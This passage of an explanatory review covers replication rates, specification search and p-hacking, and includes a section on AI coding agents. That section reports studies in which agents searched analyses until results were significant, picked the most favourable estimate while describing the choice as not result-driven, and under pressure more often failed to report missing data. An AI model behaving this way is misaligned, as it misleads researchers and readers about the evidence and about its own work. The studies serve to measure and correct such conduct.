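Lakens (2026) argues that a replication should ask the same statistical question as the original study. If the original tested whether an effect differed from zero, the replication should too, which favours judging replication by statistical significance. This is reasonable for a claim that an effect exists, but less helpful for deciding whether a treatment is worth its cost, which depends on the effect's size.

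The choice also gives replicators some freedom to make their results look more dramatic. Villaseñor and Nax found signs that projects were more likely to report rates based on confidence intervals when those rates were extreme. If so, replication projects may have publication bias too.

### How selection for significance exaggerates effects

Effects would shrink on replication even if every researcher had been scrupulous, because journals mostly publish significant results, and these tend to be overestimates.

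The amount of exaggeration depends on the true effect θ and the standard error s, which measures how much estimates vary by chance. Suppose a result is published only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. With c = 1.96 − θ/s,

average published estimate = θ + s × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c and Φ(c) is the area under the curve to its left. If the true effect equals one standard error, c is 0.96, and the average published estimate is 1 + 0.252 / 0.169 = 2.5 standard errors. The published effects are therefore about 2.5 times too large on average. A replication reported whatever its result would on average find the true effect, which would look like a drop of 60%.

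The exaggeration is much smaller in studies with more power:

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average published effect ÷ true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 1.57 | 35% | 1.7 |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 2.80 | 80% | 1.12 |
| 3.24 | 90% | 1.06 |

The drop from 0.25 to 0.10 in the SCORE replications is also 60%. Selection for significance could explain the whole drop only if the original studies typically had about 17% power. More probably, some of the claimed effects did not exist, and some researchers had inflated their estimates by searching through specifications.

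Choosing only positive results for replication adds to the drop, but probably only a little. Tyner and colleagues extracted every result they could from 200 of the papers and estimated that 89.6% were significant, so a random selection of results from these papers would also have been mostly significant.

Exaggerated effects also leave replications with less power than planned, because replicators usually calculate power from the published effect. In the invented walking study, with 64 people in each group and a true d of 0.28, the significant results would average a d of about 0.47. A team that wanted 90% power to detect 0.47 would recruit about 97 people per group, but its actual chance of a significant result would be about 50%.

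Some of the failed SCORE replications will have missed effects that were real but smaller than the original paper reported. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the size originally reported, but if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people has only about a 65% chance of a significant result.

### What one replication can settle

Van Aert and colleagues calculated how well the definitions of replication success would work with the sample sizes in the SCORE project, given that the original result was statistically significant. They concluded that one original study and one replication often do not provide enough information to determine whether the replication succeeded.

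When both studies measured the same true correlation of 0.1, the significance definition needed a replication with about 2,200 people to work well, but the median replication in their data had 556. For definitions that compare the two effects, even an enormous replication couldn't make up for a small original study, because the original effect remained uncertain.

Simple pooling was worse. When there was no true effect, it could produce a significant result up to 73% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, because the original study had been selected for its significant result. A test of whether two effects differ by less than a set amount performed best, but it was reliable only when both studies had more than about 2,000 people.

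Some researchers recommend estimating the effect size from the original study and the replication together, correcting for the selection of original studies with statistically significant results. The average correlation was 0.30 in the original studies, 0.15 in the replications and 0.19 in one of the corrected estimates. Pooling the studies without a correction gave 0.21, only slightly higher than 0.19, because the replications were usually larger and so had more weight.

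For 211 pairs, they also calculated the probability that the true correlation was 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. In 21% of the pairs, a correlation of 0 had a probability above 75%. In another 23%, none of the four values reached that level, and in psychology that share was 37%. Clear evidence of no effect was therefore much less common than a non-significant replication.

These calculations assume that both studies measured the same true effect, and they correct only for selection on significance. If researchers inflated the original effects in other ways, the combined estimates would still be too high.

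### What "about half" does not mean

The SCORE replications had a success rate of 49.3%, but the share of claims that are true could be higher, because a replication can miss a real effect. If an effect does not exist, a replication still has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction. If all the original effect sizes had been accurate, the replications would have had an average power of about 93%, and a 49.3% success rate would imply that about 52% of the claims are true. If the real effects are smaller and the average power was only 65%, the same success rate implies about 75%.

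Even this calculation is too simple, because 9.7% of papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction. If effects were absent or in the original direction, that figure would be at most about 2.5%. Some relationships may really have reversed in the new data, or one of the two studies may have had a biased design.

The rate also doesn't apply to all research. The project excluded null results and qualitative studies, and it drew on fairly prominent journals. Teams completed replications for only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, depending largely on cost and feasibility. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed ones, while the shares for education and political science fell. Expensive studies might replicate better than cheap ones because researchers plan them more carefully, or worse because they have fewer participants, and the project can't show which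 is true.

A successful replication also doesn't prove that the researchers interpreted their result correctly. Suppose that, in the walking study, the walkers took the memory test in the morning and the others took it late in the afternoon. A faithful replication would repeat the mistake and could find the same difference, even if walking had no effect on memory.

It is unclear whether the replication rate is too low. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a rate low without saying what rate would be acceptable. Tyner and colleagues agree that the ideal rate is unknown. Researchers who test unlikely ideas should expect many false leads, but a government basing a policy on research needs much more dependable results.

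If the reported effect sizes had been accurate, about 93% of the papers would have replicated, well above the observed rate, so the published results made the evidence look much stronger than it was. For a positive claim in a prominent social-science journal, a reader can start with a rough estimate of 50% that a large replication will give a significant result. This is not an estimate of the chance that the claim is true.

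### Different people, places and times

A replication can also fail because the new study differed from the original in some way that mattered. In 2016 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues raised this objection to the Open Science Collaboration's project. In one case, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

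Gilbert's team also found that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan beforehand, but only 15% did when they had not. The team concluded that the true replication rate in psychology might be quite high. Members of the project replied that authors might have withheld their endorsement because they already doubted their result would replicate.

No replication can copy an original study exactly, so replicators have to decide which details matter. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to test political behaviour. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The best choice depends on whether the claim is about Obama, presidents, or leaders in general.

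Researchers can test whether unnoticed differences between studies explain failed replications. If an effect depends heavily on the setting, many laboratories running the same study should get results that vary by more than chance. Without such evidence, critics could blame any failure on some unnoticed difference.

Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018, tried to replicate 28 psychology findings. About 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories took part, and around 60 groups of participants completed each study. Fifteen of the findings (54%) replicated, and the median effect size (Cohen's d) fell from 0.60 to 0.15. Eleven effects varied between groups by more than chance would explain, but most of these were among the largest effects, and only one was close to zero overall. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between people from rich Western countries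 and people from elsewhere.

In these studies, the setting could change the size of a solid effect but rarely explained why an effect failed to appear. An earlier project of the same kind gave more support to Gilbert's team. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that several of its effects varied significantly despite careful control of the materials and procedures.

Many Labs 2 would also have missed a problem that all its laboratories shared, such as a badly adapted procedure. Many Labs 5, published in 2020, looked for such problems in ten of the 2015 replications whose original authors had objected to the plans. Experts reviewed revised plans, and several laboratories ran both the old and revised versions. The revisions made almost no difference, with a median correlation of 0.04 under the old plans and 0.05 under the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

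This evidence comes from psychology, mostly from short tasks. It may not apply to research on wages, schools or elections, where laws and economic conditions differ between countries and change over time. In such research, a failed replication may show that the original claim was too general rather than wrong about the people originally studied.

### Laboratory biology

Experiments on cells and mice have replicated less often than experiments on people. In 2012, Glenn Begley, formerly of the drug company Amgen, and Lee Ellis of the MD Anderson Cancer Center reported that Amgen's researchers had confirmed only 6 of 53 landmark studies, most of them on cancer. They did not identify the studies, so other researchers couldn't check the figure.

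*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports a much more open test, which repeated 50 experiments from 23 influential papers and measured 158 effects. For positive effects, the median replication effect was 85% smaller than the original. Of the 97 positive effects that could be judged by five definitions of success, 40% met at least three. Null effects did better, with 12 of 15 meeting that standard, but this is harder to interpret because two experiments too small to detect anything will both find no significant effect.

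The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only about a quarter of the experiments. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were publicly available for only four of the 193. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat them without asking the authors for details. Once laboratory work began, about two-thirds of the plans needed changes.

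The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of 56 laboratories, sampled experiments from ordinary papers, rather than famous ones, by Brazilian researchers. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. The initiative planned to have three laboratories repeat each of 60 experiments, without telling them which paper an experiment came from or what the original result was. The laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that did not know the results then excluded 53 of the 143, for example because the laboratory had departed too far from the plan or had used too few samples.

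That left 45 experiments, and again the success rate depended on the definition:

| Definition of success | Experiments that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Combined replications significant in the original direction | 20% |
| Combined replication effect inside the original's confidence interval | 29% |
| At least half of the laboratories judged the replication a success | 42% |
| Original effect inside the replications' prediction interval | 44% |

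The original experiments had found a median difference of 80% between the treated and untreated groups. In the replications, the median difference was 8%.

Some replications had less power than planned because their measurements varied more than those in the original papers. Of the 35 experiments with adequate power, 26% found a significant result in the original direction, compared with 20% overall, so low power explains only a small part of the failures.

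Different laboratories replicating the same experiment often got quite different results, which suggests that conditions or skill varied. But their results usually differed more from the published result than from each other. Since these laboratories had no stake in any particular result, this suggests that selective publication or other bias in the original papers caused part of the gap.

A failed replication in this project doesn't necessarily undermine the whole paper. The organisers chose the first significant comparison in each paper, which might be a preliminary test or a low dose of a drug later studied at higher doses. The laboratories also had only one attempt at each experiment, although biologists normally adjust a procedure until it works, so the project may underestimate how often a skilled team could eventually repeat a result. Repeated adjustment may lead to an overestimate,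 because a team may stop as soon as it gets the result it expects.

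## How does specification search inflate apparent effects?

Someone with a finished dataset can try another analysis in seconds, while a biologist who adjusts a procedure until it works has to rerun the experiment each time. The economist Edward Leamer gave the classic account of trying one analysis after another in his 1978 book *Specification Searches*. As a graduate student, he had noticed that the economists who taught strict statistical theory on the top floor of their building broke its rules when fitting a model of the American economy in the basement.

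A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, such as which people to include, which outcome to study, what to control for and which statistical model to use. The usual formula for a p-value assumes that researchers made these choices before they saw the data. In a specification search, they try several specifications and decide which to report after seeing the results.

In a 1983 article, *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer reanalysed American data on murders and executions. Executions seemed to prevent murders or to increase them, depending on which other causes of murder he chose to control for. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* quotes an earlier complaint by Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer, about scientists who "cook" their data by making many observations and keeping the few that agree.

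### The choices a search covers

The invented walking study left plenty of room for a search:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Exclusions | Keep or drop the 16 people who skipped their walks, or anyone with a very low score |
| Outcome | Words recalled at once, words recalled a day later, attention, mood |
| Controls | Adjust for age, for education, for both or for neither |
| Subgroups | Everyone, only women, only people over 50 |
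| Stopping time | Stop at 64 people per group, or recruit more if the result isn't significant |

A competent researcher could defend any of these options, and published practice varies too. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reviewed how researchers discarded responses that were too fast to be genuine in about 30 articles from one psychology journal. Some used a cut-off of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, while others dropped the fastest 2.5%. *Flexibility in reaction time analysis* (Morís Fernández and Vadillo, 2020) found that combining several ways of cleaning such data can easily raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 17%, before the researcher makes any choices about the main analysis.

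Many researchers admit to making such choices after seeing the results. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) cites a 2012 survey in which more than 60% of respondents said they had left out some of a study's outcomes. About 38% had excluded data after checking how this changed the results, and 28% had not reported all of a study's conditions. The survey asked whether people had ever done these things, so it doesn't show how many papers were affected.

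### Deliberate search, forking paths and publication bias

P-hacking is specification search aimed at a significant p-value. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes or participants to reach significance. These researchers knew it was wrong, but thought it was about as serious as jaywalking.

An analysis can also depend on the data even when nobody has searched. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this problem in their 2013 paper *The Garden of Forking Paths*. Suppose the walking team measured memory and attention, saw that the groups differed more in memory, and tested only memory. If walking has no effect and the two outcomes are unrelated, this single test has a 9.75% chance of being significant, the same as if the team had run both tests and reported the better one. The error rate depends on which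 tests the team would have run if the data had looked different, and the team may not know which those are.

Flexibility becomes a problem when researchers base their choices on the data. *Assessment of Evidential Value Requires More than a Single Data Point* points out that flexibility does no harm in itself.

Specification search creates false positives that publication bias alone would not, because it affects which analysis a study reports rather than which studies are published. If 100 teams each run one planned test of an effect that doesn't exist, about five will get a significant result, and publication bias may keep the other 95 results from being published. If the teams also try different specifications, 30 or even 60 of them may get a significant result.

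### The arithmetic of picking the best result

Suppose a treatment has no effect and a team runs k independent tests at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^k

This comes to 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

Specifications that use the same dataset aren't independent. Adding a control for age, for example, may barely change the estimate. If the estimates from ten specifications all correlate with each other at 0.8, the chance of at least one significant result is about 17%, instead of the 40% it would be if they were independent.

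Search also makes effects look larger. Suppose that k specifications all estimate the same true effect with the same standard error, that each pair of estimates correlates at ρ, and that the team reports the largest estimate. On average, it will be too high by

√(1 − ρ) × m_k standard errors

where m_k is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten specifications, m_k is 1.54.

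The factor √(1 − ρ) appears because correlated estimates share part of their error. If the sample happens to contain walkers with good memories, every specification will give too high an estimate, and the team gains nothing by switching between them. The team can exploit only the part of the error that differs between specifications, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors.

The table shows the average excess, in standard errors:

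| Specifications | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 0.56 |

The inflation can depend more on how much the specifications differ than on how many there are. Searching ten unrelated specifications exaggerates the effect more than searching a hundred that correlate at 0.8.

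In the walking study, with 64 people per group, the standard error of d is about 0.18. If the true d is 0.28 and the team picks the largest of ten estimates that correlate at 0.8, it will report 0.40 on average. This inflation occurs even if the team would publish any result, so it adds to the exaggeration that selection for significance causes. With four times as many participants, the standard error would be half as large, and the average reported estimate would fall to 0.34.

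Search also makes a significant result weaker evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true, 80% of the significant results were true at a power of 0.8. If search raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 30%, as seven independent tests of each hypothesis would, there are 240 false positives instead of 40 alongside the same 160 true positives, and only 40% of the significant results are true. Search also gives real effects more chances to reach significance, but even if researchers detected all 200, only 45% of the significant results would be true.

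### Simulated searches

Simmons and colleagues showed how easily a search can produce an absurd result. They randomly assigned students to listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece that came with Windows 7, then asked for their dates of birth. They analyzed 20 students, adjusting for their fathers' ages, and found that those who had heard the Beatles were younger, with an adjusted mean age of 20.1 years against 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040).

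Everything in that description was true, but it left out that the researchers had played a third song to other students, asked several unrelated questions, and checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

They also simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect for each of several kinds of search, starting with 20 people per group:

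| Choices the researcher could exploit | Experiments with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Comparing all three experimental conditions, or any two | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra participants | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, extra participants and gender | 30.9% |
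| All four | 60.7% |

A threshold of 0.01 would help, but using all four choices would still give a significant result 21.5% of the time. Repeated testing during data collection also raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after adding each new person to both groups, up to 50 per group, has a 22% chance of a false positive. "False-Positive Psychology" reports that many of its authors' colleagues thought this practice made almost no difference.

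The 60.7% figure applies to a researcher who tries every option before giving up. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated 12 kinds of p-hacking at several levels of persistence, and the false-positive rate varied widely. Switching between versions of the same statistical test raised it only to about 7.5%. Analysing two subgroups separately, such as men and women, raised it to just over 10%. Trying 12 methods of removing outliers raised it to almost 30%, and testing 10 unrelated outcomes raised it to about 40%.

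Combining methods raises the false-positive rate by less than these figures suggest, because the analyses reuse the same data and their results are correlated, as in the formulas above. Removing outliers raised the rate by 10 percentage points when it was the only method, but by only 3.5 points after the simulated researcher had tried three others.

A larger sample hardly reduces the chance that a specification search will produce a false positive, because the search moves the estimate by a certain number of standard errors and the significance test uses the same unit. But standard errors are smaller in large samples, so the false positives have smaller effects. A significant d of 0.5 is therefore hard to explain by a search alone if the sample had thousands of people, but not if it had 40.

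Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 also reduced false positives. It cuts them to a tenth when nobody searches, and the drop in the simulations was smaller but still large.

### Traces in published papers

Some evidence of search comes from comparing doctoral dissertations with the journal articles based on them. In one such comparison, which Stefan and Schönbrodt describe, several authors had added conditions to their hypotheses in the article, such as a control for another variable, and more of the results were significant in the articles than in the dissertations. In another study they cite, about two-thirds of 2,470 p-values reported as exactly 0.05 were larger values that had been rounded down.

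For most papers, nobody outside the team knows which analyses the team tried, so researchers look for patterns across thousands of p-values. If many teams keep trying analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05, p-values should pile up just under that threshold. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports such a pile-up, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from p-hacking and how much from selective publication.

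Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016), in *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back*, examined 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just under 0.05, and estimated that the surplus made up 10% to 20% of the barely significant results. Journals' preference for significant results could not explain the whole pattern, so they concluded that researchers had chosen specifications that turned near misses into significant results.

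The problem varies with the research method. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 economics journals and found the strongest signs of p-hacking and publication bias in studies that used instrumental variables. This method estimates the effect of something like schooling from an outside influence on it, such as the distance to the nearest college. Randomised trials showed fewer signs, perhaps because they leave researchers fewer choices. The five most prestigious journals did no better than the others.

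Published papers alone can't show whether authors searched for significant results or journals rejected results that just missed significance. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined manuscripts submitted to an economics journal, including those it rejected. Results already bunched at the significance thresholds when the papers were submitted, so the journal's editors and reviewers had not caused the bunching. Reviewers preferred significant results, but editors were more likely to reject papers with barely significant results before review. Overall, peer review hardly changed the distribution. This suggests that authors caused the bunching, although some may have done so by not submitting studies with null results.

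Statistical tests for p-hacking can miss it. In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024) worked out how different kinds of search change the distribution of p-values. If researchers stop as soon as they get a p-value below 0.05, the distribution has a sudden break at 0.05, though a visible hump appears only in special cases. If they run every analysis and report the smallest p-value, the whole distribution shifts smoothly towards zero, and most tests miss it. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that both methods produce equally many false positives, so researchers may have searched even if p-values don't pile up just below 0.05.

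One popular method, the caliper test, can also give false positives. It compares the number of results just above and just below a threshold, but Elliott and colleagues note that real effects of certain sizes can also produce a surplus on one side. They add that tests based on p-values can't generally separate p-hacking from publication bias without further assumptions.

Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) were more reassuring in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*. They used software to collect p-values from papers across the sciences and concluded that p-hacking is widespread but usually weak compared with the real effects. They therefore thought it unlikely to change many of the conclusions scientists draw from meta-analyses. However, they relied on the pattern of p-values below 0.05, which reveals only some kinds of search.

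None of these methods can show whether a particular paper's authors searched, but a reader can check whether its studies succeed more often than their sample sizes make likely. Five independent studies with 35% power would all give significant results only about once in 200 attempts. If a paper reports five such studies, all significant, its authors probably searched or left out some failures. Simmons and colleagues make the same argument and suggest assuming that a study with fewer than 50 people per group has too little power unless there is evidence to the contrary. In 2011 they had recommended at least 20 per group, which they now call "comically low".

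### Searches that shrink the standard error

A result is significant at the 0.05 level when the estimate is about twice its standard error. Researchers can therefore reach significance by shrinking the standard error without changing the estimate.

Elliott and colleagues model one form of specification search with data collected over time. Unemployment this month resembles unemployment last month, so 100 months of data contain less information than 100 unrelated observations. The researcher must decide how many neighbouring months to treat as related, and each choice gives a different standard error for the same estimate.

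Suppose a study estimates an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, so that p is 0.13. Another defensible specification gives the same estimate with a standard error of 0.15, so p falls to 0.046 and the study looks more precise than it is. A meta-analysis usually weights each study by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so this study's weight rises from 25 to 44. If the only other study found an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.15, the combined estimate rises from 0.17 to 0.20.

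Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) call this problem "spurious precision" in *Spurious Precision in Meta-Analysis of Observational Research*. It also undermines common corrections for publication bias, which assume that the most precise studies are the least biased. Irsova and colleagues propose judging a study's precision partly by its sample size, which is harder to manipulate than a standard error.

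### AI coding agents

Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed in their simulations that researchers search by hand and soon run out of ideas or patience. That limit doesn't apply to AI coding agents, which are language models that can open data files, write and run code, and revise an analysis after seeing its results. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used such agents.

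*Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would p-hack under pressure. In 640 sessions, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The instructions varied in how they described the research and how hard they pushed for a significant result.

According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents refused when asked directly for significant results and called the request scientific misconduct. But when the instructions presented the search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents worked systematically through different specifications. They inflated the results more when the research design left more choices open.

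Newer agents search even without that kind of disguise. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, participants and controls. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

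Testing all 18 measurements once would produce at least one significant result at most 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna must have exploited other choices too, such as subgroups or controls. The same agent also reported a significant result 97% of the time on real data from three published economics studies, after the researchers had shuffled or invented the treatment so that it could have no effect.

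The researchers had encouraged the agents to explore and to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so the agents weren't necessarily deceiving anyone. Some agents also tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but the correction didn't work because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

In one example of specification search, the researchers gave GPT-6-Luna international survey data and asked it, on behalf of a pro-immigration think tank, for the most compelling finding about immigration and public support for welfare. The model ran the same analysis on six welfare questions and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012), even though that result didn't suit the think tank. As it worked, it wrote that running the other analyses was a check and not "a result-driven decision", a note that a human analyst might have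 written in good faith.

Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. The researchers used this to measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the p-value. They reran the agent on many smaller samples of the same data and counted how often it chose the same analysis as before. It did so in 79 of 500 samples where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original, but in only 32 of 500 where it didn't. Correcting for this preference raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant.

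In the simulated trials with no effects, the same correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But it also reduced power. When the programme had a real effect that a planned test would have detected 79% of the time, the corrected analysis detected it only half the time. The method also takes hundreds of extra runs for each result.

The exact wording that distorts an agent's analysis may soon stop having that effect as models change. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers told agents to favour or oppose immigration, and the agents tended to report results that suited their role. Gunsilius and colleagues got similar results from the same kind of model, but the role had no effect on two newer ones. One of these, GPT-6-Luna, searched for significant results even though it did not take sides.

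Pressure can also make agents less likely to report that they can't do a task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on tasks where data or code was missing and the correct response was to say so. Under normal instructions, Claude Code did this every time and Codex did it 90% of the time. When the instructions pushed them to confirm a result, Claude Code's rate fell to 70% and Codex's to 60%.

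Using language models to label data, for example to sort thousands of speeches by tone, also gives researchers more choices. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn that a researcher can keep changing the prompt or the model's settings until the labels give the desired result. A reader who sees only the final labels can't tell how many prompts the researcher tried. *Reporting Under Pressure* describes a test of 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science, in which such choices changed the labels enough to reverse statistical conclusions.

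### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that p-hacking doesn't necessarily raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a researcher tests 20 hypotheses at the 5% level, gets a significant result only for the thirteenth, and reports only that one. If none of the effects exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Many statisticians and philosophers therefore say the true error rate is 64%, not 5%.

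Rubin replies that 64% is the error rate for the claim that at least one of the 20 effects exists. The researcher claimed only that the thirteenth effect exists, and tested that claim once, with a 5% error rate. On this view, the unreported tests are irrelevant to the thirteenth, just as the error rate of one brand of pregnancy test is irrelevant to another brand. He accepts that p-hacking exists and that hiding null results can sometimes bias the conclusions people draw.

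He sets aside the share of significant results that are false. *The N-Pact Factor*, a study of psychology journals, calls this share the false-positive rate of a literature. Readers care about it because they usually see only the significant results, and it is also a way to test his argument.

Suppose 50 teams divide up the 1,000 hypotheses from the earlier example, test 20 unrelated ones each, and report every significant result. Of the reported results, 80% are still true, as they would be if 1,000 teams had tested one each. Rubin is right in this case. The unreported null results don't weaken the reported claims, and 5% is the correct figure to use.

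The answer changes if all the tests are of the same claim. Suppose a team has seven independent ways to test whether walking improves memory, and announces an improvement if any one of them gives a significant result. A false claim then has a 30% chance of passing, and at most 45% of the announced claims are true. Under Rubin's own rules, the higher rate also applies to a claim that rests on any one of several tests. But the paper will report a single test, so a reader who relies on it will use 5% instead of 30%.

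The experiment with AI agents shows both error rates. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result for 98% of the original datasets, and all of those results were false. Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the agents' chosen analyses to new datasets with no effects, and the analyses gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Each test was therefore sound by itself, as Rubin's argument requires. The 5% error rate applies when a chosen analysis is run on new data, but not when it is run on the data used to choose it.

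## Do results survive when others reanalyse the same data?

Readers can't see which specifications researchers tried and left out of a paper, but another analyst with the data can run some of them. The analyst usually starts with reproduction, checking whether the original analysis gives the published numbers. In the social and behavioural sciences, it mostly does when researchers have shared their data and code, but most have not. When independent analysts choose their own methods, about three-quarters reach the original conclusion, though their estimates of the effect's size often differ.

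### Getting the published numbers again

SCORE, the programme behind the replications of 274 claims, also tested whether published numbers could be reproduced. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers from the same 62 journals and ten-year period. They searched the papers and online repositories, then emailed the authors. They obtained the authors' data for 144 papers (24%). For another 38, they found the original source, such as a public survey, and tried to rebuild the dataset from it.

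They completed the check for 143 papers. For 53.6%, every statistic they compared exactly matched the published one. For 73.5%, the results matched at least approximately, meaning effects within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. This margin is generous, since a published p-value of 0.04 would still count as a match if the check produced 0.08.

Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, gives these rates:

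| What the analysts had | Papers | Exact match | At least approximate match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from the original source | 40 | 11% | 38% |

A reproduction can fail even when the published number is right. The second analyst may have used slightly different data, misread a vague description or made a mistake. Miske and colleagues also counted seven papers as failures because the files were incomplete or unusable.

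They could confirm the results, at least approximately, of only 17.5% of all 600 papers. This figure better reflects how much of the literature an outsider can verify. The 73.5% figure is probably closer to the share of papers that report their numbers accurately, although authors who share data may be more careful than those who don't.

Medical research has similar gaps. *Evaluating the reproducibility and verifiability of nutrition research* examined 18 studies of potatoes and colorectal cancer, none of which had publicly shared data. The researchers obtained data for two and could reproduce one. They cite a better result for randomised trials in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, where another team obtained the data and fully reproduced the main outcomes for 46%.

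### Where the numbers get lost

Most problems with reproducing results arise before the final analysis, when researchers turn raw data into the dataset they analyse. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, had 67 teams try to reproduce 64 articles published in 2024 and 2025 in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible from the final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The share that could not be reproduced at all was 9.0% using the final dataset and 37.3% using the raw data.

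In the walking study, the raw data would be 144 lists of remembered words and a log of everyone's walks. The team has to decide whether a misspelled word counts, match each list to the right person in the log, and define "skipped most of their walks" before dropping the 16 walkers. If the team shares only the finished table of 128 people and their scores, readers can confirm the averages of 16.6 and 15.0 but can't check how the team excluded the other 16 people.

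Final datasets were fully available for 74.6% of articles in the sample, but raw data and the scripts that clean them were fully available for only 46.3%. Missing files therefore partly explain the low success rate from raw data.

Clear instructions may help too. When the data and code came with clear instructions, 87.5% of articles were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half when the instructions were unclear or missing. But only about 16 packages had clear instructions, and Brodeur and colleagues note that people who write good instructions may also write better code.

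An earlier check of the same journal found a lower success rate. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) tested 25 articles from 2014 and 2015 that had earned a badge for open data. They reproduced the chosen results of 36% of the articles by themselves and another 24% with the original authors' help. The two studies defined success differently, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure how much the journal improved.

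### Coding errors

Rerunning an author's code also repeats the author's mistakes, so a result can reproduce exactly and still be wrong. In the *Psychological Science* project, teams that read the code found errors in 43% of the articles. The share with a problem rises to 63% if mistakes in how articles reported or documented their statistics are included. Most of these problems were minor, but about a quarter of all articles had at least one that could affect an estimate, its significance or its interpretation.

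The Institute's larger project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), found coding errors in about 25% of 110 recent papers. The worst errors included many duplicated observations and a treatment variable mislabelled for many or all of the people studied. The true rate is probably higher, because many authors had not shared the raw data or the code used to prepare them.

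Random coding errors make results less accurate but don't bias them in any one direction. They would cause bias if researchers checked their code mainly when they disliked the result. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six trials in which matching lessons to pupils' level had raised test scores. They then analysed invented data for a similar trial in two states.

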